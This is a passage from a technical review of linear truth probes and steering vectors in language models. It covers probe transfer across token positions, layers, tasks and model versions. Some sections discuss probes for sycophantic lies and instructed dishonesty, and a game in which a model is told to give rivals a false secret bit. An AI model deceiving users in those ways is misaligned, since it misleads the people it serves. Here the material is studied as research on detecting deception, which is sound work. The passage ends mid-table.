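The choice of tokens could produce the same result. Suppose the activations are at (1, 1) for the last words of true statements, (−1, 1) for the last words of false statements, and (0, 0) for all earlier tokens. True and false statements differ only along the first axis. But if nearly all the negative examples are earlier tokens, the mean-difference direction is about (1, 1) for true statements and (−1, 1) for false ones, so their cosine is about 0. Both directions include the second axis because it separates last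 words from earlier tokens.

A third class can have a similar effect for probes that read only the last token. Suppose true, false and invented statements are at (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Subtracting the average of the other two classes from each class gives the directions (1.5, −0.5) for true and (−1.5, −0.5) for false, which have a cosine of −0.8. The cosine can therefore be above −1 even when a single axis separates true from false.

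### Statement tokens and answer tokens

A model may represent whether a statement is true without using that information in its answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied this problem in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and in their post-trained versions. Post-training is further training that turns a base model, which simply predicts text, into an assistant.

In Laubrock's main task, the model judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. He fitted some probes to the average activation over the text's tokens and others to the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. He then tested each base model's probes on its post-trained version, and vice versa, always at the place where they were fitted.

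After post-training, probes on the text lost at most 0.15 of d-prime on average at any layer, while probes at the last token lost between 0.7 and 1.9 on average in the upper third of the layers. Many probes on the text already had the highest measurable score, which could hide a loss. But for short chat messages, where scores were lower, the largest loss was only 0.16. Post-training therefore changed activations at the last token far more than those in the text, at least along the directions the probes use. The experiment did not test whether a probe trained on the text also works at the last token.

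Laubrock also exchanged activations between versions of the same model. The table shows how well Apertus 1.5 8B's answers distinguished human-written from AI-written summaries of textbook chapters, measured in d-prime, after exchanges at layer 16 of 32. The fine-tuned version comes from the first stage of post-training.

| Activations from the other version | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
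| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| At the text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| After the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

Exchanging activations at the tokens after the text was enough to transfer the effect of fine-tuning in both directions, while exchanging those at the text's own tokens changed almost nothing. In earlier layers of Apertus, the activations at the text's tokens also carried part of the effect.

Laubrock repeated parts of the study with Marks and Tegmark's statements, but stored activations for the truth probes only at the last token of the prompt. For negated city statements, the probes could read truth almost perfectly at that token in every model, yet several base models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected these answers. By the middle layers, the change behind the correction was at the tokens after the statement. In earlier layers, the statement's own tokens also contributed,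 strongly in one of the four models in which Laubrock traced the change.

This makes the prompt's final token in Marks and Tegmark's map harder to interpret. The activation there can hold both the truth of the statement and the answer the model is about to give. If a model judges every training statement correctly, truth and answer have identical labels, so a probe can track either one or a mixture. A direction at "Answer:" might then differ from one at the full stop because it includes the upcoming answer. Statements that the model misjudges would separate truth from the upcoming answer, because the two differ for those statements.

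### The same token in different contexts

A direction can also stop working because the text around a token changes, even if the token's role stays the same. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found this for a property other than truth when they studied how models reassemble a word split into several tokens. They counted a split as successful if the activation at the word's last token, near the end of the model, was similar to the activation for the unsplit word.

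Busigin and Pinter computed a mean-difference direction between successful and failed splits, using isolated words. They then tested it on other words in Wikipedia sentences, using each word's last token in both steps. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, the direction's AUROC was 0.91 on words in sentences, compared with 0.94 on isolated words. In deeper layers, its AUROC on words in sentences fell well below that of a probe trained on such words. They attribute this to attention, which by those layers has brought in information from the rest of the sentence.

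A truth probe trained on single statements could have the same problem on long documents. Even a short statement involves context, since "France" is true or false only in combination with the words before it. But a paragraph before the statement could add components to the activation at "France" that were absent from the training data.

### How much evidence there is on positions

Each of these experiments tests a direction somewhere other than where it came from, but what changes differs from study to study:

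| Study | Direction from | Tested at | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | end of a bare statement | "Answer:" in an evaluation prompt | the instruction |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | last token of a statement | all its tokens | most tokens had no truth value |
| Bao and colleagues | last token of a statement | last token of an answer to a question | the form of the text |
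| Laubrock | text or last prompt token | the same place | the version of the model |
| Busigin and Pinter | last token of an isolated word | last token of a word in a sentence | the context |

Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements and tested them on multiple-choice and trivia questions. They report that the probes generalized effectively, while Poulis and colleagues describe the same results as weaker than those for logical combinations of statements. An answer can end in a word instead of a full stop, but statements and quiz answers differ in so many other ways that this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of token position.

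Two steering experiments also used truth directions at tokens where they had not been fitted. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark fitted a direction at the full stop but added it at all the influential sites at the end of the statement, including the last word. This changed the model's answers, though adding it at the full stop alone might have been enough.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added their directions at the token just before the one that settles the truth value, such as "in" before "Latvia". They compared the effects on the probabilities of the correct continuation and a random one. The effects differed by 0.44 residual standard deviations for sAwMIL's direction and 0.16 for the mean-difference direction. A direction from later tokens can therefore affect the model's predictions when added before the truth value is settled. But the measure uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether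 the correct word became more likely.

None of these experiments fits separate truth directions at "France" and at the full stop of the same sentences, then measures their cosine similarity or tests each probe at the other token. The closest comparison is between bare statements and evaluation prompts, but there the instruction also changes. These studies therefore provide almost no direct evidence on whether neighbouring tokens share a truth direction. Testing this would take little extra compute, because a model computes the activations at both tokens whenever it processes the sentence.

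### Finding the matching token in another prompt

Counting tokens from the end does not identify the same position in different models. Chat models receive messages in a template, a fixed format with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. As Laubrock notes, some of these tokens come between the user's text and the model's answer. The number of these tokens depends on the model.

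Suppose a user sends "The city of Paris is in France." to two models. Both models' templates add an end-of-message marker and a label for the reply, but one also adds a line break and a start-of-reply marker between them, and another line break after the label.

| Position from the end | No template | Two added tokens | Five added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | full stop | reply label | line break |
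| Second | "France" | end-of-message marker | reply label |
| Third | "in" | full stop | start-of-reply marker |

The third token from the end is "in" when no template is used. With a template, it is the full stop in one model and a template marker in the other. A researcher who compared the models at this position could mistake the difference in tokens for a difference in how the models represent truth.

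The number can also change within one model family. The templates of some reasoning models open a section for reasoning before the answer. Laubrock closed this section immediately, leaving an empty section that adds tokens between the question and the answer. Template tokens may also carry information of their own. Laubrock cites research suggesting that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at these tokens.

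Counting from the start has a different problem, because tokenizers split names into different numbers of tokens. If a country's name has three tokens, "the last word" could mean any of them. Busigin and Pinter's work suggests using the last one, since that is where the models they studied combine the parts of a word. But the last token does not always represent the whole word well. When they split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", Llama-2-7B predicted continuations such as "raft", as if "d" had started a new word.

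The number of tokens in a word or name also affects which layers are comparable. By layer 2 in Llama-2-7B, activations at the last token contained most of the information needed to reassemble a two-token word, but for six-token words this took until layer 6. A layer-3 probe might therefore read an incomplete representation at the last token of a long country name but a complete one at "France".

Tokenizers can also split punctuation differently. The quotation mark and full stop that end the Spanish translation statements may be one token in one tokenizer and two in another. It is safer to define sites by role, such as "the last token of the country's name" or "the token that contains the statement's full stop", and to check the tokenizer's output for each model. Tokens with the same role may still function differently, as the full stop in LLaMA-2-70B shows. Repeating the patching map for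 each model and kind of statement would show whether the chosen token affects the answer in every case.

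## What similarity shows about a shared property

Suppose a researcher fits truth directions at two sites, computes their cosine similarity, and tests each probe at the other site. The cosine and the transfer result can each be high or low. None of the four combinations establishes whether the model represents the same property at both sites, but each is consistent with a different set of explanations and needs a different follow-up experiment.

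### Four combinations of cosine and transfer

In this table, a "high" cosine is close to the noise ceiling and well above the baseline from random labels. Transfer is "good" if a probe does nearly as well at the test site as one trained there.

| Cosine | Transfer | Possible explanations | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | One direction marks truth at both sites, or marks a confound at both; the residual stream carries any direction forward | Test both probes where truth and the confound disagree; repeat with random labels |
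| High | Poor | More noise along the probe at the test site; a shifted threshold, if the measure is accuracy | Compare the class means and the spread of the scores at the test site |
| Low | Good | An added component; different noise; too few examples; several directions that each carry the label | Compare mean differences from separate halves of the data; remove one probe's direction and test the other probe |
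| Low | Poor | Different properties; one property in different coordinates; different noise | Fit a map between the sites on unlabelled text, then test where the candidate properties disagree |

Gilg and colleagues' preference probes have high cosine similarity and transfer well among late layers, but have low cosine similarity and transfer poorly between early and late layers. This agreement between cosine similarity and transfer doesn't show which property the probes detect.

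Tsatsos also found high cosines and good transfer, but between models rather than sites. The direction for harmful requests turned by 17–35 degrees between the four base models and all their successors, yet the AUROCs of the unchanged probes moved by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the benchmark that supplied the training prompts. The false alarms on harmless prompts show that part of what transferred was a response to alarming language.

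A direction can transfer poorly despite a high cosine, because a small difference in weights can matter a lot if it falls on a very noisy coordinate. Suppose truth shifts the first coordinate by 3 at the test site, where that coordinate has a within-class standard deviation of 1. The second coordinate is unrelated to truth and has a standard deviation of 50. Weights of (1, 0) give an AUROC of 0.98. Weights of (1, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.995 with those weights, but the second coordinate adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the score, which lowers the AUROC to 0.66.

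### Labels that fit two properties

We would expect high similarity and good transfer if both probes detect the same confound, even though this combination looks like the best evidence for a shared representation. Jayabahu studied an extreme case with a simple game. A language model receives a secret bit in its system prompt, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite.

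| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On the ally trials, the secret bit always equals the prescribed answer, so fitting a probe for either one is the same calculation and gives the same weights. The labels alone can't show which of the two properties the probe detects.

On the rival trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer have opposite labels. Swapping the labels, like flipping the sign of the score, turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so the probe's AUROCs for the true bit and the prescribed answer must sum to 1. The first section's AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, at the last layer of Gemma-2-9B, is therefore also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

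What the probes detected also changed with depth. In one training run, probes fitted on ally trials at earlier layers ranked the rival trials perfectly by the true bit, but the AUROC of the ally probes on rival trials fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. Probes fitted on both ally and rival trials, where the bit and the prescribed answer differ, had an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 4 to the last layer. So the bit was still readable at the layers where the ally probes' ranking had reversed.

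A moderate change in a probe's weights can switch it from one such property to another. Suppose the first coordinate is +1 or −1 for the secret bit, and the second is +1 or −1 for the prescribed answer. Weights of (2, 1) and (1, 2) give the same scores on every ally trial, +3 or −3. But a rival trial with bit 1 has the activation (1, −1), which scores +1 with the first weights and −1 with the second. The two probes therefore rank the rival trials in opposite orders, even though their cosine is 0.8. In four of Jayabahu's trained models, the last-layer cosine between probes fitted on ally trials and probes fitted on both kinds of trial was 0.53–0.59.

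Even when the labels are identical, a probe doesn't necessarily follow the prescribed answer. In two models that gave every rival the same answer, the ally probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. The comparison with probes fitted on both kinds of trial is also limited because those probes had about twice as many training examples and may have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt.

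Affirmative city statements have the same problem as the ally trials, except that the confound is close association or the likelihood of the text instead of the prescribed answer. Two of the early probes of Poulis and colleagues, which reverse on negated statements, could therefore each work at the other's layer even if neither detects truth.

Even transfer to new subjects doesn't rule out a confound. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated whether a model's answer is correct from whether the model judges it to be correct. The two usually agree, but in cases of confident disagreement, directions fitted to correctness labels often ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. The pattern developed across the middle and late layers and also appeared on two benchmarks for which Lu fitted no new directions.

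Directions built for different purposes are occasionally nearly the same. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built one direction by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the activation for the correct answer to the same question. They built a second by subtracting the activation for a question with no answer instead, and this direction mostly captures whether an answer is present. At layer 12 of Llama-3.2-1B, the two directions had a cosine of about 0.99. At the layer they chose by validation, the first direction gave the right answer to 44.7% of science questions and the second to 26.1%, about what guessing among four options would give.

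### Frozen and refitted probes

Studies that refit a probe at every site change the activations and the probe's weights at once. The two were separated in an experiment on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B by Jayabahu, who gave the model 15 versions of an instruction about what to tell rivals. For each version, Jayabahu fitted a new probe on the ally trials. Jayabahu also used the probe from one reference version, without refitting, to score the trials from the other 14.

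| Probe | Lowest AUROC on rival trials | Highest AUROC on rival trials |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted for each version | 0.080 | 1.000 |
| Frozen | 0.875 | 1.000 |

For the version with the largest gap, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same set of rival trials, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. The frozen probe's old weights still worked, although a researcher who saw only the refitted probe's results might conclude that the new instruction had reversed the model's representation of the bit.

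Comparing layers can lead to the same mistake. Suppose truth and association are both readable at layers 10 and 20, and the training set contains only affirmative statements. Slightly different noise could lead the fit to rely mainly on association at layer 10 and mainly on truth at layer 20. The cosine between the two probe directions would then be low, and only the layer 20 probe would work on negated statements, even if the model represented both properties identically at both layers.

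Each row of the transfer matrix shows how one set of weights performs at every site, so the matrix already contains the frozen comparison. To catch this problem, the test set has to include statements that have some of the candidate properties but not others.

A frozen probe can show whether the same weights still work, but the probe must be refitted to show whether the information is still linearly readable in some form. Jayabahu also used a version of the game in which the model had to infer the bit from a comparison, such as which of two queues was longer. Probes fitted on both ally and rival trials from the original game had AUROCs as low as 0.282 on this version, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24.

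### Several directions for one label

Low cosines can be just as misleading. Suppose the difference between the class means is (3, 3, 3, 3) at two sites, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. Any one coordinate then separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.98. If the probe at one site used only the first coordinate and the probe at the other used only the second, their cosine would be 0, but each would still work at the other's site.

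It is also correct to say that these activations have a single truth direction, (1, 1, 1, 1), which separates the classes by 6. So finding several perpendicular directions that predict truth does not mean that the model represents truth several times.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a feature's pattern can be almost perpendicular to the weights that read it, and that different features can have almost the same direction. Suppose one feature adds (1, 100) to an activation and another adds (−1, 100). The cosine between them is 0.9998. Weights of (0.5, 0.005) still distinguish them perfectly, giving a score of 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, but these weights have a cosine of only 0.02 with the first feature's vector.

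This example depends on a feature vector that is about 200 times as long as the weight vector. The paper also proves that such cases can't occur if both lengths must be close to 1. Two vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 1 only if they are identical. Real activations need not meet this length condition, so comparing probe weights at one site with a mean-difference direction at another could give a low cosine for a feature that hasn't changed.

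### Joint training and erasure

A probe trained on one domain may also miss a direction that works across many. Ying and colleagues compared different kinds of truth and found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on statements that followed an instruction to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on only one. They conclude that a general direction can exist even if separately trained probes do not transfer.

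To find out what else the activations contained, they removed directions in stages:

1. They trained a probe on all domains together and recorded its direction.
2. They removed the component along that direction from every activation and trained a new probe on what remained. Repeating this gave a series of perpendicular directions. The first five were accurate in every domain.
3. They did the same for smaller groups of domains, to remove directions that only some of them share.
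4. They trained probes on each domain separately, using the remaining activations.

The probes from the last step were accurate in their own domains but mostly near chance in the others. So the activations contained domain-specific information about truth, even though the original probes for ordinary kinds of truth had transferred almost perfectly.

In another experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label. After they removed this information about truth for one domain, the accuracy of probes for that domain fell to chance. New probes for the other domains were still nearly perfect on their own data, but they transferred to some domains and failed on others. Ying and colleagues interpret this to mean that different groups of domains share different directions.

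A jointly trained probe can succeed without a shared direction. The table compares two cases with three domains, A, B and C, and independent noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The joint probe uses the average of the class differences for A and B.

| | Shared component | No shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Class difference in A | (3, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 5, 0, 0) |
| Class difference in B | (3, 0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 5, 0) |
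| Class difference in C | (3, 0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 0, 5) |
| AUROC of A's probe on B | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| AUROC of the joint probe on A and B | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| AUROC of the joint probe on C | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The joint probe works almost equally well on domains A and B with or without a shared component. Without one, the probe adds two unrelated directions, and each supplies the signal in its own domain. Only performance on domain C, which was not in the training data, distinguishes the two cases.

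This kind of sum works less well as the number of domains grows. With ten perpendicular directions of equal strength, each domain would keep only 1/√10 of its separation. To reach an AUROC of 0.95 in every domain, each domain's own probe would have to separate the classes by about 7.4 standard deviations. But probes for the five ordinary kinds of truth in Ying and colleagues' data already transfer to one another, so a sum of one direction for those five and a few for the kinds of lying could explain the joint probe's success. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be combinations of more specific ones.

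### The dispute over tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for separate directions in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and another language model judged whether each answer was correct. The main probes used the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the token that ends the answer.

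Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5 and transferred poorly. The exceptions were pairs trained on similar tasks. For example, the probes for the general-knowledge datasets TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine above 0.7 and worked on each other's data. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59.

Azizian and colleagues also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. For most pairs of tasks, the coordinates used by the two probes overlapped by less than 15%. When they plotted the activations, most tasks formed separate clusters, and the activations differed more between tasks than between right and wrong answers.

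They then trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. It did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh dataset, and a nonlinear probe did no better. The seventh dataset's probe also performed worse when it was restricted to a weighted sum of the other six datasets' probes. They conclude that models probably have several task-specific "geometries of truth".

The geometric evidence is weaker than the transfer evidence. Two directions with a cosine just below 0.5 are far from perpendicular. Probes with few nonzero weights can also use different coordinates simply because those coordinates carry nearly the same signal. The sparsity penalty then favours keeping only one, and small differences in noise can determine which.

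Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. They take this as evidence that the directions are nearly perpendicular, because overlapping directions would interfere with one another. But seven identical directions would give the same result, since their sum points in that same direction. Directions would interfere mainly if the cosines between them were negative.

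Ying and colleagues reply that a probe may transfer poorly only because it has missed the general direction. They also attribute the modest correlation of 0.59 to the ordinary cosine, since the Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer far better in their own data.

This reply works better against the argument from cosines than against the argument from transfer, because a better measure of similarity doesn't improve a probe that fails on a new task. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples from domains in its training data, whereas Azizian and colleagues left out a whole task, which is a harder test. The results are compatible, because a probe can work in every domain it was trained on and still fail in a new one, as in the table's case without a shared component.

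More varied training may still help. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which the accuracy of probes trained on single datasets fell by about 25% on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. Six datasets may be too few to average out what is specific to each task. The two studies also used different labels, since Azizian and colleagues classified the correctness of a model's own answers, which may depend on its confidence, while most of Ying and colleagues' statements came from prepared datasets.

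Armstrong and colleagues provide newer evidence for separate directions. In two small models, they found correctness directions for science questions, high-school biology and common misconceptions, and each pair had a cosine between −0.15 and 0.15. The science direction worked on the biology questions, which are from the same domain but a different benchmark, and failed on the misconceptions. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to the low cosine between the science and misconceptions directions. But the science and biology directions also had a low cosine, so a low cosine can't be the whole explanation.

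Their directions also come from only 50 questions each. For Llama-3.2-1B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, the signal-to-noise ratio they report for the science questions implies a noise ceiling of roughly 0.4, so the true cosines could be more than twice the measured ones.

### From tasks to sites

The same reasoning applies to positions and layers. Low cosine similarity between directions found at different sites does not rule out a common direction, and a jointly trained probe that works at all its training sites does not prove that there is one. But the empirical results do not carry over directly, because Azizian and colleagues compared tasks within each site, not sites with one another. They repeated this comparison at two layers and two token positions and got similar results each time.

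Transfer between sites is also weaker evidence of which property a probe detects than transfer between tasks, because the sentence and any confound in its wording stay the same.

Poor transfer between sites has fewer possible explanations than poor transfer between tasks. The sentences and labels are the same at both sites, so differences in subject matter or difficulty can't cause the failure. It must come from how the activations represent the sentence, noise in the activations, or the fit.

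A more informative experiment would train one probe on activations from several sites and test it at a site outside the training set:

1. Choose several token positions where the truth value is available, such as "France", the full stop and the colon of a later "Answer:", and several layers at each.
2. Split the statements into training and test sets by city.
3. Subtract the average activation at each site. Then divide all activations at a site by one number, their typical length, so that late layers with longer activations do not dominate.
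4. Train a single probe on the activations from all sites except those in a held-out group.
5. Test it at the held-out sites on new affirmative statements and on negated ones.
6. Compare its AUROC with those of each held-out site's own probe and the best probe from any single training site.

The held-out group should be a whole token position or a block of neighbouring layers. Holding out only layer 16 would make the test too easy, because layers 15 and 17 contain most of the same vector. An unrelated label, such as whether the country's name is long, can again serve as a control.

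If the pooled training data contain only affirmative statements, the results would have these interpretations:

| AUROC on affirmative statements | AUROC on negated statements | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | A common direction for truth, or for something else that "not" reverses |
| High | Near 0 | A common direction for close association |
| High | Near 0.5 | A common direction for a cue that the negated statements lack, or a mixture of truth and association that cancels out |
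| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | No evidence of a common direction |

Adding negated statements to the training data would stop the probe from relying on association alone. The test would then need other cases where truth differs from a property that usually accompanies it. These could be common misconceptions, which are false but often repeated, or statements that the model misjudges.

Training a probe on pooled data from more sites dilutes whatever is specific to each one. Suppose every site has a shared component of 3 and a separate one of 4, as in the earlier table's case with a shared component. A probe trained on one site separates the classes at a new site by 1.8 standard deviations. A probe trained on two sites separates them by 2.2, and one trained on eight by 2.7, close to the maximum of 3 from the shared component alone. If performance at the held-out site rises like this as the researcher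 adds training sites, that is evidence of a shared component that single-site probes largely miss.

Ying and colleagues trained some probes with each token as a separate example, which pooled positions within a layer. But they tested these probes on activations averaged over the response, so the results don't show whether a pooled probe works at a position absent from its training data.

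## Testing whether the model uses both directions alike

Even a pooled probe that works at every token and layer shows only that truth can be read from the activations there. The model's later layers may respond to something else. Suppose truth shifts an activation by (3, 4), each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and later layers respond only to the first coordinate. A probe on the second coordinate has an AUROC of 0.998, but changing that coordinate does not affect the model's answer.

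Finding out what the model uses requires changing the activation and measuring the output. A small change δ changes the output score by about g · δ, where the gradient g gives the score's sensitivity to each coordinate of the activation. In this example, g is (1, 0).

### The swap test

If later components treat the directions from sites A and B alike, the two directions should have the same effect when inserted at the same site. One can test this as follows:

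1. Fit a direction at each site with the same method, using different sentences, and scale both to length 1.
2. Run the model on new statements and change the activation at site B along one direction. The change can add a fixed amount, remove the component along the direction, or patch in that component from a statement with the opposite truth value.
3. Record how far the log odds of "true" over "false" move.
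4. Repeat with the other direction, with random directions, and with directions fitted to random labels.
5. Do the same at site A.

The size of the change has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the class difference is (3, 0) at A and (3, 4) at B, which gives the unit directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the gradient at B is (1, 0.5).

| Change at B | Effect of A's direction | Effect of B's direction |
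|---|---|---|
| Add 3 units | 3 | 3 |
| Patch the average false statement with the average true one | 3 | 5 |

Patching makes A's direction look weaker only because the classes at B are 3 apart along A's direction and 5 apart along B's own. Adding vectors of equal length along each direction shows how strongly later layers respond to it, while the effect of patching also depends on how much the model's activations vary along that direction. Removing a direction has the same problem as patching, so a study should report the average length of the component it removed.

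The two directions have equal effects in the first row but are different, since their cosine is 0.6. Any two directions have the same effect on a score if their difference is perpendicular to g. Measuring several outputs, such as a true-or-false judgement, a correction of the statement and an inference from it, makes such a coincidence less likely.

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat. In 4,096 dimensions, a change along a random direction typically has 1/64 of the effect of a change of the same size along the gradient. Directions fitted to random labels are a harder baseline, because they tend to lie along the directions in which activations vary most.

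Published experiments usually include only part of this test. For example, Tigges and colleagues fitted a sentiment direction to template reviews and removed it at the commas in real reviews, but did not compare it with a direction fitted at commas.

### Adding a truth direction at several sites

Marks and Tegmark fitted their truth directions at the latest influential site at the end of a statement, which in LLaMA-2-13B is the full stop after layer 15. They then prompted the model with two labelled examples about Spanish words, a new statement such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and the words "This statement is:". They added the direction for false statements and subtracted it for true ones, at every influential site they had found by patching over the statement's last word and full stop.

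Their measure, the normalised indirect effect, uses the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, it is

effect = (D* − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋),

where D₋ and D₊ are the average differences for unmodified false and true statements, and D* is the average for false statements after the intervention. If D₋ is −0.6, D₊ is 0.6 and D* is 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 1 is complete success.

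Each cell gives the effect of the mean-difference direction, followed by that of logistic regression:

| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 / 0.13 | 0.90 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.99 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 / 0.33 | 0.97 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 / 0.28 | 0.79 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
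| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 0.54 | 1.03 / 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.05 | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

The gap between the methods is large in the 13B model and mostly small in the 70B model, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. But the comparison does not match the size of the change. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own score, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. For a probe with weights w and a class difference d, this gives the vector

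θ = (w · d / |w|²) w.

This vector is the projection of d onto w, so its length is |d| times the cosine between them. If logistic regression's weights have a cosine of 0.3 with the mean difference, the vector is 30% as long as the mean difference. Its weaker effect in the 13B model could therefore be partly due to its shorter length.

The training texts for the last row of the table ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one, and were not factual statements. Probes trained on them did worse than chance on some truth datasets, yet the mean-difference direction had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model. This effect may not mean that the direction represents truth. For the Spanish statements, truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95, so a direction for likely text could push the answer the same way as a truth direction.

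The experiment shows that a vector from one site, fitted to sentences about cities, can change the model's judgement of Spanish words when added at a group of sites. It doesn't show that every site in the group responds to the vector, because the vector was added at all of them together. The total added may also grow with depth, since the residual stream carries each addition forward. After eight successive layers, the additions would sum to eight times the vector's length if the layers did not cancel any of it.

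The experiment also does not compare the vector with one fitted at the last word. A swap test would add each vector at one token and one layer at a time. If the vector fitted at the full stop had 90% of the effect of the last word's vector when added at the last word, this would be good evidence that later components use the two vectors similarly.

### Steering vectors moved between layers

Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) took such vectors from one layer and added them at others. They paired multiple-choice questions that ended in different answer letters, one for a behaviour such as sycophancy and one for its opposite. The vector for a layer is the mean difference between the paired activations at the answer letter. They added it at every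 token after the user's prompt.

In Llama 2 7B Chat, vectors worked best when taken from and added at layer 13 or nearby layers. The layer-13 vector also worked at other layers, and it had a larger effect at some earlier layers than at layer 13. Panickssery and colleagues conclude that the direction represents the behaviour generally rather than in a way specific to one layer.

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes a similar result in Gemma-2-9B. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, each with its own vector. The paper takes an influential feature from layer 28 and finds the most similar features in other layers.

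The table compares the cosines with the steering effects. It also includes Nguyen and colleagues' vectors for making a model mention a hint, one of which comes from layer 3. The first two studies show their results as plots, so the table gives only the trends for those.

| Study | Cosine between layers | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Falls with distance, more slowly in the second half of the model | The layer-13 vector works at other layers, better at some earlier ones, with a steep drop around layer 17 |
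| *Key Path Identification* | Similar features have lower cosines further from layer 28 | Their own effects also tend to fall, but the layer-28 vector works about as well at earlier layers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The layer-3 vector aligns with none of the others, which have cosines of 0.72–0.91 | The layer-3 vector still makes the model mention hints on other benchmarks |

If a vector from a later layer also works when added at an earlier one, that is weak evidence that the two layers share a direction. When we add the layer-13 vector after layer 10, the residual stream carries it to layer 13, and later components can respond to it as usual. This works even if layer 10's own direction for the behaviour is perpendicular to the layer-13 vector.

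One could control for this by adding the vector after layer 10 and subtracting it after layer 12. Any remaining effect would have to come from how layers 11 and 12 responded to the vector.

The steep drop around layer 17 is just as hard to interpret. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model may already have used the relevant information by then. If so, even a vector fitted at layer 20 would do little there, and the layer-13 vector could fail at layer 20 without the direction having changed. Dividing the moved vector's effect by the effect of the target layer's own vector is more informative, at layers where the target layer's own vector has an effect large enough to measure.

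Differences in length also complicate this ratio. Activations grow with depth, and Panickssery and colleagues left each layer's vector at its natural length. Because of normalisation, a vector of a given length has a larger effect where the activations are shorter, which could explain why the layer-13 vector did better at some earlier layers.

In another experiment, Panickssery and colleagues moved vectors from the base model to the chat model at the same layer, which avoided the problem of carrying vectors forward. The cosine between the two models' vectors fell with depth except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. The effect transferred best between layers 10 and 15, so here high cosines and strong transfer occurred in roughly the same layers.

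### A general truth direction with little effect

Ying and colleagues found directions that classify truth in many domains, but these may not be the ones the model uses when it answers questions. They tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

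They then added each direction to the output of the MLP in layer 15 with a coefficient of −2, which is negative presumably because they treat lying as the positive class. The 14 domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, while the domain-general one lowered it by 0.07. These small changes multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93.

The effects were larger where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. In the tenth of questions where it favoured that answer most, the average effect was about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. Where the model initially favoured the wrong answer, neither kind had much effect. The effective specific directions mainly made wrong answers less likely, while the general direction raised the probability of both answers, especially the wrong one.

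Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe can find a general direction by adding together specific ones, while only the specific ones affect the output. Suppose one coordinate carries the truth of factual statements and another carries honesty towards a user who expects agreement. A probe along their average direction, (0.71, 0.71), can then work well in both domains, like the joint probe in the earlier case without a shared component. But if the gradient for factual answers is (1, −1.2), adding one unit has these effects:

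| Direction | Effect on factual answers |
|---|---|
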